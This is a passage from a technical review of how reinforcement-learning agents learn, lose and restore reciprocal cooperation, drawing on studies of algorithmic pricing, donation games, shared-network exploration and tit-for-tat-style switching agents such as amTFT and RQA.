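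Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back to where they had been, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the rival dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that undercut earned less than it would have by keeping its price, typically 3 to 4 per cent less after discounting later profits. Forced cuts lasting five periods had similar effects.

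No pair behaved like grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to random exploration during training, which regularly led each program to cut its price. A pair that punished every cut permanently would soon have been stuck with low prices. If this is correct, accidental defections in training helped produce policies that could recover from later ones.

Calvano and colleagues also tried a form of withdrawal, in which a seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. This reduced cooperation more than any of their other variations. The programs earned less than 60 per cent of the available extra profit and responded mildly to undercutting, which was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. Calvano and colleagues attribute the drop both to the uncertainty and to the many more situations each program has to learn about in a changing market,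 so it doesn't necessarily show that the programs were sensitive to a partner's leaving.

### Did the programs learn to punish?

Calvano and colleagues interpret the fall in prices as a learned punishment that keeps both sellers from undercutting. Several of their results fit this interpretation. Programs earned little more than competitive profits when they had no memory, and so could not respond to a price cut, or when they gave little weight to future profits. Across training settings, profits were higher when the response to undercutting was harsher. After a small forced cut, both programs then charged less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would produce this overshoot but a mechanical return to the system's resting point would not.

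Critics have since challenged this interpretation on several grounds. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars too. A seller that raises its price gives customers to its rival, so punishing it would not obviously help deter defection. Epivent and Lambin also report that programs may settle on outcomes worse than competition and penalise any departure from them. They accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium, but human cartels are not known to work this way.

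Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran the most thorough check so far, on 1,024 trained pairs with frozen policies, and confirmed the original result. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 per cent of pairs both sellers later returned to their earlier prices. But when the experimenters forced one seller's price up to the joint maximum, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs, and the sellers again returned to their earlier prices.

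The return was almost inevitable. A program that stores two prices, each with 15 possible values, can be in only 225 situations. Once learning stops, each situation leads to exactly one next situation, so play must end in a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same fixed pair or cycle, so those programs would have gone back to their usual prices after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on pairs of programs filled with random numbers, which returned to their earlier price in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs. Training made the return faster, about 5 periods instead of 14, and more likely to end at high prices. Researchers who count recoveries without such a baseline can easily attribute to training something that random policies also do.

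A Q-learner of this type stores a separate entry for every situation and has no information that a price of 1.74 is close to 1.78, so a small price cut can move it to an entry where the learned price is much lower. This also weakens the overshooting argument, which assumes that a small disturbance should produce a small response.

Some strategies that punish defection also return to cooperation from any outcome, so none of this rules out punishment. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) simplified the market to two prices, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts alone earns 0.3679 and leaves its rival with 0.1180. In 41 per cent of their training runs, both programs learned win-stay lose-shift. As in the donation game, two players using this strategy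 soon return to cooperation from all four possible outcomes. In this market, the strategy does deter undercutting. A seller that always charged the low price against it would alternate between earning 0.3679 and 0.2229, averaging 0.2954, which is less than the 0.3375 from cooperating.

But in about 53 per cent of den Boer and colleagues' runs, the final strategies were not best replies to each other, though prices could still be high. They argue that strategies with no system of rewards and punishments can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. In Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021), for example, the programs learned schemes that did not depend on the rival's actions, and prices stayed high because of what he calls self-punishment. Something similar may have happened in the original experiment, where the program that undercut often kept its price low after regaining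 control, although its rival's last price had been high.

Other results suggest that Q-learners do not all respond to defection in the same way. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, a 2025 manuscript, reports that its most successful programs learned win-stay lose-shift, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a program that punishes a deviation for exactly one period. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives theoretical conditions under which such programs keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they play grim trigger.

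### Whether defecting pays

The most informative test of a punishment meant to make defection unprofitable is whether any defection is still profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single period of undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of their pairs. They then calculated the best possible plan against each frozen partner, allowing for all of the partner's responses, and found that it would raise an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both agents were already playing their best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The paper concludes that prices stayed high because random exploration had died out by the end of training, so neither agent ever tried the more profitable plans.

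This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues, who found that both programs were playing best replies in about half of their runs and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation considered only a single departure followed by a return to the program's usual policy, whereas theirs allowed a program to keep departing. If so, both figures can be correct, but this is their interpretation of the earlier procedure, and Calvano and colleagues describe what they calculated simply as a best response. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent, so differences in training explain only part of the gap.

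Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation in a later paper. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise it, they distinguish genuine collusion from high prices that result merely from optimistic initial estimates, and count their own programs as genuinely collusive because of how the programs respond to price cuts and because cooperation depends on the weight given to future profits. The dependence on future profits is still good evidence that future consequences shaped what the programs learned, but the later tests cast doubt on the argument from price cuts. Although the programs did learn responses that make a brief price cut unprofitable, it is doubtful that they learned a general rule for punishing defection, and their return to high prices is not evidence of one.

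### Unfamiliar partners

A program that had learned such a rule should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs after learning had stopped. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximizes joint profit. The average fell from 0.67 with the original partner to 0.13 with a new one. It was no higher when both programs had settled on the same price with their original partners, so disagreement about which price to charge cannot explain the fall. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they exchanged partners, but their programs were still learning and recovered much of the loss.

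The frozen programs often caused the breakdown themselves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each one with a scripted grim-trigger player that would have cooperated indefinitely if the program had too. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it, and high prices never returned. A hand-written policy of the same size could punish a rival for as long as it defected and then resume cooperation, so the programs' memory was not the obstacle.

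These failures matter for any agent that will meet partners it did not train with. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) states that such an agent needs to reciprocate with partners that are willing to cooperate, resist those that try to exploit it, and adapt when a partner follows different conventions. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games built for this problem, places trained agents among unfamiliar ones, including in social dilemmas. However, an agent's total reward there is only indirect evidence of how it handles defection. An agent can score well against defectors by never cooperating with anyone, and a low score may mean that it was exploited or that it gave up on a partner that would have returned to cooperating.

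Du and colleagues see a lack of variety in training as a central difficulty, because agents need to encounter sufficiently diverse behaviour to cope with unfamiliar partners. Both sets of experiments fit this view. The pricing programs had each trained with a single rival and failed with almost every other rival. The Trading Game agents were around three others every night but got most of their trading experience with one of them, and only some could trade with anyone else.

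## How further learning erodes or restores forgiveness

Freezing an agent's policy before forcing its partner to defect shows how the agent responds, but not what it would have learned from the defection. An agent that keeps learning may become less forgiving, which can make a temporary breakdown permanent, or it may learn to cooperate again. The outcome depends on the learning rule, how fast the agents learn relative to one another, and how often they act at random.

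### What moves forgiveness up or down

In the donation-game model of Wolfe and Plotkin, an agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. As explained earlier, raising either p or q increases an agent's own payoff only if its partner's r = p − q exceeds c/b.

The two probabilities don't change at the same speed, however. An agent uses p only after its partner cooperates and q only after its partner defects. If a partner with gap r cooperates in a share x of rounds, the agent's payoff gradients are proportional to:

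- for p, (br − c)x
- for q, (br − c)(1 − x)

If the partner nearly always defects, forgiveness falls quickly and p hardly changes. If the partner nearly always cooperates but is too forgiving, p falls first, because the agent learns it can defect without retaliation.

### From random policies to defection or generosity

Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations had 2,500 agents with b = 1 and c = 0.5, so cooperating more raised an agent's payoff only against partners with a gap above 1/2. The agents started with random values of p and q, which always stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, as if every agent occasionally made a mistake. At each step, every agent adjusted its p and q in the direction that most increased its average payoff against the whole population. In one population, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, while in the other the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39.

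Random policies have an average gap of zero, so p and q both fell at first, and the fast learners soon lost much of both. As defection spread, there was less cooperation to respond to, so p fell more slowly. Against a population that always defects, forgiveness (q) falls 999 times as fast as p. The slow learners had changed little before this point, so those that started with a high p kept most of it but lost their forgiveness.

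Both populations reached a point where every agent had the minimum forgiveness of 0.001. The distribution of p at that point determined what happened next. The population with equal learning rates had the higher average p, but the other had some agents with much higher values. These agents had a disproportionate effect because, when two of them meet, a chance act of cooperation is likely to start a long run of mutual cooperation.

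To check that the distribution of p was what mattered, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates at this stage. The population that had learned at varied rates still became cooperative when they gave all its agents the same, sufficiently low rate. The population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection when they gave its agents varied rates. Introducing varied rates this late didn't help because they can preserve reciprocity but not create it.

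With equal rates, p kept falling until every agent always defected. When the rates varied, the agents with high p made cooperation advantageous, p rose across the population, and forgiveness then recovered. By step 5,800 every agent had p = 0.999, and average forgiveness was 0.41. Forgiveness kept rising slowly towards 0.499, just under the limit of 1 − c/b at which a partner gains as much from defecting as from cooperating. Two agents with forgiveness of 0.499 earn 0.499 each per round, compared with 0.0005 for two that always defect.

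The last part of this recovery was very slow. When the simulation ended after 25,000 steps, one agent was still exploiting the others, with p at 0.68. A follow-up calculation used 125 agents to represent the population, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran for another 10 billion updates. It came close to the generous policy but did not reach it.

At some ratios of benefit to cost, no amount of variation in learning rates was enough to produce cooperation. The results were also much less predictable in groups of 10 than in groups of 1,000, where the starting policies are a more reliable sample of all the possible ones. This matters for most of the experiments described so far, which involved two to four agents.

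### When established cooperation is disturbed

At the generous policy, each agent's gap is exactly c/b, so its partners earn the same whatever they do. No agent has a reason to change, but even a tiny disturbance can push the population away from that policy.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by raising the forgiveness of all 250 agents in a generous population by one millionth. With equal learning rates, the population collapsed into defection. With varied rates, it also moved away from generosity at first, but the slow learners again kept a high p, and the population returned after shrinking oscillations.

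They also proved that a population with equal rates cannot recover from a disturbance of this kind. The proof assumes that:

- all agents have the same policy after the disturbance
- that policy's gap is below c/b
- all agents share one learning rate η, with ηb no greater than (1 − c/b)²

The simulation met the last condition, since 0.2 is less than 0.25. Because the agents are identical, every agent faces partners whose gap is below c/b, so p and q both fall. The gap can widen again if q falls faster than p, but the limit on the learning rate prevents any step from taking it past c/b, so neither probability rises again.

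The same gradients determine the order in which cooperation fails. As identical agents learn in small steps, q² + (1 − p)² stays constant. Agents that start near p = 1 and q = 0.5 first become more willing to defect against a cooperating partner, then lose their forgiveness as defection spreads. When forgiveness is nearly gone, p is still about 0.5, and from there it declines slowly to its minimum. A small shared drop in forgiveness is much less dangerous because it widens the gap between p and q beyond c/b, so learning raises forgiveness again.

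The paper's abstract describes recovery under uniform learning as "provably impossible", but the theorem doesn't cover cases where different agents are displaced in different directions. The evidence for those cases comes from simulations. Wolfe and Plotkin displaced a random share of the 250 agents by up to 0.01 each, in 500 runs with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. No agent in the equal-rate populations returned to p = 0.999, while every agent in the varied-rate populations did.

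These disturbances were small changes to the agents' policies, unlike a single forced defection, which two generous players can recover from without learning anything. The simulations show that cooperation can collapse even when no agent is forced to defect, because learning agents will exploit partners that have become slightly too forgiving. They don't show whether a population would recover from a large shock or from the arrival of permanent defectors.

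Random noise can substitute for varied learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to every update, a population with equal rates also became generous. But of 1,000 isolated pairs with noisy updates, 98.9 per cent were cooperating less than 5 per cent of the time by step 1,240. Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, likewise argue that meeting random partners from a population can reverse the defection that selfish agents learn in self-play. They attribute this partly to forgiving agents, whose continued cooperation lets others return to cooperating.

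### How Q-learners leave mutual defection

A gradient learner that always defects, facing partners that do the same, can't return to cooperation through small policy updates. A Q-learner sometimes returns to cooperation if its initial estimate of the value of cooperating is high enough.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that self-play leads from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift under certain conditions, which are easy to work out for the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.6. Permanent mutual defection is worth 0, and permanent mutual cooperation 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. Suppose that both copies start by defecting, and that they estimate the value of cooperating as 1 after mutual defection and 3 after mutual cooperation.

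As the two copies keep defecting, their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 0. Once it drops below 1, their starting estimate for cooperating after mutual defection, both cooperate. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between earning 2 and earning 0. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 1.875 in this cycle, and their estimate for it falls towards that value. When it drops below 3, their starting estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation, both keep cooperating. If that starting estimate had been 1.5 instead of 3, they would have stayed in the cycle.

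Bertrand and colleagues also trained a neural network in self-play, and it too moved from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift.

Self-play doesn't seem to be essential in practice. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Barfuss and Meylahn, *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, in which Q-learners that each kept their own estimates still cooperated most of the time. Those agents kept changing strategies but played win-stay lose-shift more often than any other. The paper's explanation is that agents learn from a limited sample of interactions, so their estimates fluctuate, and a fluctuation can move them out of defection.

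Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied this effect by varying the number of interactions in each update, or batch size. Random fluctuations shrink in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so smaller batches make learning noisier. In their simulations, agents that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner with smaller batches. However, this test used a single-round stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Fluctuations in that game only have to move the agents between two stable outcomes, whereas mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a single-round donation game.

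### Patience and learning speed

For cooperation to last in the repeated donation game, agents also have to care enough about future rewards. Geng and colleagues derived how much for Q-learners that remember one round and rarely explore:

| Strategy of both agents | Discount factor needed | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | More than 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | More than 1/2 |

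Win-stay lose-shift requires more patience because it punishes defection less. An agent that defects against it gains c immediately and loses b − c in the next round, when both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Defecting is therefore a net loss only if γ(b − c) > c. Bertrand and colleagues' condition for win-stay lose-shift reduces to the same formula in the donation game.

Grim trigger needs less patience, but Geng and colleagues found that random exploration makes it unstable when agents are very patient and explore rarely. This is probably because, once both agents are defecting, an agent that tries cooperating may do so just as its partner cooperates at random, which restores mutual cooperation for a long time. For a patient agent, that chance can be worth the lost payoff. In 100 simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, agents that started out always defecting typically learned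 win-stay lose-shift.

Two Q-learners don't settle on tit-for-tat. If the partner plays tit-for-tat and γ is more than c/b, retaliating only prolongs the exchange of defections, so the agent learns to cooperate even after a defection. Further learning makes the agent more forgiving, until it cooperates unconditionally. If the partner is also learning, it can then gain by defecting.

Agents may also keep changing policy without losing cooperation. Geng and colleagues trained a population to choose among 100 fixed policies, each with its own p and q. The population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat and then to a generous policy with q = 0.24. This resembles the recovery in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, where reciprocity also had to spread before forgiveness could return. Geng and colleagues' population then kept cycling through generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and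 a policy that mostly does the opposite of its partner's last move, while cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent.

Geng and colleagues' conditions assume slow learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that also varied the learning speed. The experiment paired two Q-learners in a game equivalent to a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. Cooperation was high when the agents learned slowly and valued the future, and moderate when they learned slowly but were short-sighted. When they learned too fast, they could end up always defecting even if they valued the future.

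With a high learning rate, a Q-learner's estimates depend mostly on its latest rewards, so one random defection by its partner can change what it does next. Slow learning averages over such events. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, however, the advantage of slow learners came from agents learning at different speeds. Those differences sustained cooperation, so slowing every agent equally would only delay the collapse.

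### Exploration and shared networks

Random fluctuations in what agents learn can help them escape from defection, but random actions make reciprocity less rewarding. If an agent chooses between cooperating and defecting at random in a share ε of rounds, the gap between its responses to cooperation and defection shrinks from r to (1 − ε)r. With c/b = 1/2, a gap of 0.6 is enough to make cooperating with the agent worthwhile. If the agent acts at random 20 per cent of the time, the gap falls to 0.48, which is too small. Bertrand and colleagues found a similar limit for win-stay lose-shift. In their experiments, agents never learned to cooperate when they took the action they estimated to be worse 20 per cent of the time.

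Exploration during training can also affect behaviour after training. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared a single neural network, which used the last moves of an agent and its neighbours to estimate the value of cooperating and of defecting. Sharing a network is common because it reduces the computation needed to train many agents. After 95,000 training steps, Weng and Lee froze the network and measured cooperation for another 5,000 steps.

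The payoffs amount to a donation game with c = D and b = 1 + D, where D sets the severity of the dilemma. At D = 0.25, cooperation was fairly high when agents had explored little during training, and it fell steadily as exploration increased. The more agents had explored, the milder the dilemma had to be for cooperation to stay above 55 per cent. Results were averaged over 30 runs per setting, and the decline persisted with larger populations, different network sizes and different optimisers.

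Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the shared network. The same observation, such as four cooperating neighbours, can reflect a stable group at one time and chance cooperation at another. Experience from all 900 agents goes into one pool, so the network learns a single value for both cases. As exploration increased, the average difference between its estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, although training remained stable.

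This shrinking difference cannot fully explain a switch to defection. During the final measurement, a temperature setting of 0.10 kept agents' choices partly random. At that temperature, an agent whose estimates differ by 0.1 picks the better-rated action about 73 per cent of the time, and one whose estimates are equal picks each action half the time. As the difference vanishes, cooperation should therefore approach 50 per cent. It should fall well below that only if the network rates defection higher. Weng and Lee also report a check in which agents supposedly always took the better-rated action, but they give its temperature as 1, which by their own formula makes choices more random.

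To test the role of sharing a network, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. The groups' tolerance for a severe dilemma fell at first as exploration increased, then partly recovered. Splitting the network made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the cut-off from 55 to 15 per cent.

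Giving the shared network both the current level of exploration and the progress of training as input worked better, and cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. Adding only the exploration level helped when exploration was low but hurt when it was high. These results support the idea that the network had been confusing different stages of training.

The pattern of connections mattered too. Cooperation declined in almost the same way on the grid and on two other networks with four neighbours per agent, one of them random. On a small-world network, which adds long-range links to mostly local ones, it was low at every level of exploration. (The paper's abstract blames random networks for this, which doesn't match its results.)

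Weng and Lee report cooperation as an overall rate, not separately for each combination of neighbours' moves, so their results don't show whether agents stopped forgiving or never learned to reciprocate. The frozen network takes five binary inputs, so it has only 32 possible observations. Computing its probability of cooperating for each one would show how it responds when one, two or more neighbours defect.

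## Agents that switch between cooperating and defecting policies

In the experiments described so far, an agent's response to defection came from training. A designer can instead specify the response by training separate policies for cooperating and defecting, then writing a rule that selects between them at each step. This extends tit-for-tat to games in which cooperating takes many actions, but the rule must detect defection from a series of ordinary movements and set how long to retaliate.

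### Cancelling the partner's gain

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, call their version approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Before meeting any partner, the agent trains twice in self-play. In one run, each copy receives only its own reward, which produces the defecting policy. In the other, each copy receives the sum of both rewards, which produces the cooperative policy. During the game, the agent then follows this procedure:

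1. It starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's actions with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place.
2. If the two differ, it simulates many continuations of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from deviating.
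3. It adds these gains to a running total, and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold T.
4. Once the total passes T, it calculates how many steps of mutual defection, k, would cost the partner more than α times the total, where α is greater than 1. It follows the defecting policy for k steps, resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a partner gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation. One round of retaliation is enough if α is below 2. With b = 1.5, the partner loses only 0.5 per round of mutual defection, so the agent has to retaliate for at least three rounds. In general, the number of rounds of retaliation after a single defection, k, must exceed αc/(b − c).

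amTFT resumes cooperating after k steps whatever its partner does, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the partner to cooperate again. Because a countdown triggers amTFT's return to cooperation, that return is not evidence of what the agent has learned. Against a permanent defector in the b = 3 game, the agent would cooperate in every second round and lose 0.5 a round on average, as much as win-stay lose-shift loses. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest limiting such losses by raising α after each retaliation, much as gradual tit-for-tat lengthens its punishments.

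They also prove that, if mutual defection hurts the partner enough in every state, the partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates and defecting whenever the agent retaliates. The proof assumes exact value estimates and a partner that knows when the agent is retaliating. The published procedure doesn't include a way for the agent to know when its own partner is retaliating, so one amTFT agent would count another's retaliation as a new defection. In the b = 3 game with T close to zero, two copies would take turns defecting after a single lapse, just as two tit-for-tat players do. A higher T lets the agent overlook isolated lapses, but the total doesn't fall when the partner cooperates, so occasional mistakes eventually trigger a retaliation.

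### Tests against cooperators, defectors and learners

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where scoring a point earns 1 and costs the other player 2. Two cooperating Pong players gently hit the ball back and forth without trying to score. For comparison, the experiments also included both component policies and a form of grim trigger, which defected for good as soon as the partner took any action other than the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. The average results in Coins were:

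| Strategy | Reward when playing a copy of itself | Reward against a defector, minus what a defector would earn there | Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defecting policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Partners earned more reward by cooperating than by defecting only when they played with amTFT. This was also true in Pong, where a partner that cooperated instead of defecting gained 2.5 with amTFT but lost 14 or more with any of the others.

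Grim trigger did no better than permanent defection. There are often several equally good routes to a coin, and grim trigger treated a harmless difference in route as a defection, so two copies soon stopped cooperating. With amTFT, a detour that gains the partner nothing adds nothing to the total on average. Defining defection by its effect on rewards is probably the method's most useful idea, since two agents' movements are unlikely to match exactly in any large environment.

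These partners all had fixed policies, but in a further Coins experiment Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed only one player's strategy and let the other learn from scratch to maximise its own reward. The learner learned to exploit the cooperative policy, and also took coins of both colours when its partner defected. It learned to cooperate with amTFT, and both players earned more. The researchers could not repeat this in Pong because training was unstable.

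### Judging a partner by the agent's own rewards

To use amTFT, an agent must see what its partner does, know the partner's rewards and run many simulations. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, avoid monitoring the partner at all. Their agent has the same two policies but looks only at its own average reward so far. It cooperates while this average is above a threshold and defects otherwise. The threshold is

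T = (1 − α)R₁ + αR₂,

where R₁ is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate and R₂ its average when it cooperates with a defector. Here α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how lenient the agent is.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, R₁ is 2 and R₂ is −1, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 1.7. Suppose two such agents, A and B, cooperate for nine rounds and B then defects by mistake. A's average payoff falls to exactly 1.7, so A defects in the next round. B's average is 2.1, so B cooperates. A earns 3 and B loses 1, which brings both averages to about 1.8, so both agents cooperate again. B has in effect compensated A, which Peysakhovich and Lerer liken to giving flowers as an apology.

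The response to a partner's defection depends heavily on when it happens. After 90 rounds of mutual cooperation, the same agent would keep cooperating through nine defections in a row and start defecting only after the tenth. In the donation game, if both agents' averages fall below the threshold at the same time, both would defect and earn nothing, which would lower their averages further, so they would never cooperate again.

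Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, a partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. However, the partner can exploit the agent's leniency by keeping that average just above the threshold. With these payoffs, it could defect in slightly fewer than one round in ten and earn almost 2.1 a round instead of 2.

The method worked well in Fishery, a game where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 but grow to be worth 3 if they reach the other side, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner. In games of 1,000 steps, an agent using the method earned 125 when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 141 for a pair of cooperative policies and 64 for a pair of defecting ones. The agent's partner earned 64 more by cooperating than by defecting.

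The agent that used its own rewards to detect defection failed when those rewards depended more on luck. In a riskier version of Pong, a player who conceded a point lost 20 with a probability of one in ten, instead of always losing 2. The average loss was the same, but the agent could concede many points before it could detect defection from its rewards. Over 1,000 steps, its partner earned 5.7 more by defecting than by cooperating. Against amTFT, which estimates the expected effect of each action, the partner earned 2.5 less by defecting.

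Bad luck can also make a cooperative partner look like a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by rolling one of two dice, chooses the die that usually gives an equal split, and rolls an unequal one. An agent that responds only to rewards would retaliate. It would probably also retaliate if a partner withdrew and this lowered its rewards, because it can't tell a partner that has left from one that is defecting.

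### Reciprocity as a reward

Eccles and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built reciprocity into the agent's reward rather than into a switching rule. According to *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the learner estimates how prosocially its partner is behaving, and this estimate changes the learner's reward so that it learns to match the partner's behaviour.

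Rewarding an agent for matching its partner's behavior removes the need to train two policies and write a rule for choosing between them. But two agents that always defect also match each other, so this reward is not enough to start cooperation. At least one agent needs another reason to cooperate first. Because the agent learns its response to defection, it may also respond unpredictably to kinds of defection it never met in training.

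### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), by Morri and colleagues, again uses explicit switching between two policies. Unlike an amTFT agent, an RQA agent never sees its partner's rewards and can learn both policies while playing with the partner. However, it needs to see the full state of the game and the partner's actions.

The agent first learns a three-part model of its partner. An encoder summarises the history of states and both players' actions. An inference function turns this summary into a probability distribution over a hidden variable that represents how the partner is currently behaving. A "conjecture" function then predicts how the partner would respond to each action the agent might take. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises sudden jumps in the hidden variable from one step to the next.

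The agent also learns an ordinary value function, Q(s, a, a′), which estimates its own future reward in state s if it takes action a and its partner takes a′. RQA derives two further value functions from this one:

- cooperative: Q(s, a, a′) + α₁Q(s, γ(a), a)
- defecting: Q(s, a, a′) − α₂Q(s, γ(a), a)

Here γ(a) is the partner's predicted response to a, and the experimenter sets the weights α₁ and α₂. The second term swaps the players' roles to estimate what the agent would earn in the partner's position, and uses this estimate in place of the partner's actual reward. One policy learns to maximise the cooperative function and the other the defecting one.

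One example is a single round of the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and both weights equal to 1. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, the cooperative function gives 2 + 2 = 4 for cooperating and 3 − 1 = 2 for defecting, while the defecting function gives 2 − 2 = 0 for cooperating and 3 + 1 = 4 for defecting. If the agent expects its partner to defect, the cooperative function still gives more for cooperating (2) than for defecting (0). The cooperative policy therefore cooperates whatever the agent expects its partner to do, and only the switching rule protects the agent from exploitation.

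Swapping roles makes sense only if the two players have the same actions and similar incentives. When Morri and colleagues tested games with unequal payoffs, pairs of cooperative RQA agents still reached the best joint outcome. In their prisoner's dilemma, though, both players ranked the four outcomes in the same order.

### When an RQA agent switches

The agent decides when to switch by keeping a running statistic G, which starts at zero:

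Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + δₜ).

The agent calculates δ by taking the value it would expect if its partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy and subtracting the value it expects given what the partner actually did. The role-swapping term is the same in both values and cancels out, so δ measures only how much the partner's action reduced the agent's expected value. When G passes a threshold, the agent follows its defecting policy for K steps, then resets G to zero and returns to cooperation.

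Suppose the cooperative policy cooperates 90 per cent of the time. When the agent cooperates in a round of the donation game, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If the partner defects, the agent gets −1 and G rises by 2.7. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 and G falls by 0.3, though never below zero. Nine cooperative rounds therefore cancel one defection. With a threshold of 5, the agent would not retaliate after an isolated defection but would after two in a row.

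This handles occasional mistakes better than amTFT's total, which doesn't fade. However, K is fixed in advance, not calculated from the partner's gain, so the retaliation might be too short to make defecting unprofitable. In this example, a partner that defected in every tenth round would never trigger retaliation.

### Inducing cooperation in ordinary learners

Morri and colleagues paired RQA agents with learners that used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. They chose PPO because pairs of PPO learners had cooperated least in earlier tests. When the RQA agent had only its cooperative policy, the PPO learner exploited it. In a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and gave a player 4 for defecting against a cooperator, the RQA agent averaged 0.7 and the PPO learner averaged 3.7.

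With switching, they tested two versions. One RQA agent trained both policies in self-play and then stayed frozen while its partner learned. The other learned both policies during play with the PPO learner. The joint rewards at the end of training were:

| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO learner and frozen RQA agent | PPO learner and learning RQA agent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
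| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

(In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Matching numbers pay their face value. Otherwise the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2.)

The frozen agent's success resembles that of amTFT with a learner in Coins. The learning agent's result is more surprising, because both players' policies were changing at once and neither had cooperated with anyone beforehand. Both results are strong evidence that a switching partner can make an ordinary learner cooperate, but they don't show that the learner became reciprocal. A learner whose partner reliably punishes defection has little reason to learn anything beyond always cooperating, and Morri and colleagues did not test how the trained PPO agents would respond if a partner defected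 permanently.

Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4-by-5 grid, where agents can "zap" each other out of play for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 for pairs of cooperative RQA agents. The PPO learner removed more dirt when its partner switched, averaging 189 units instead of 160. But the pair's total reward was 16, compared with 18 when the RQA agent always cooperated and 14 for two PPO learners. These averages come from only five runs and their error ranges overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The result was probably weak because a zapped partner cannot clean, so retaliation hurts both players.

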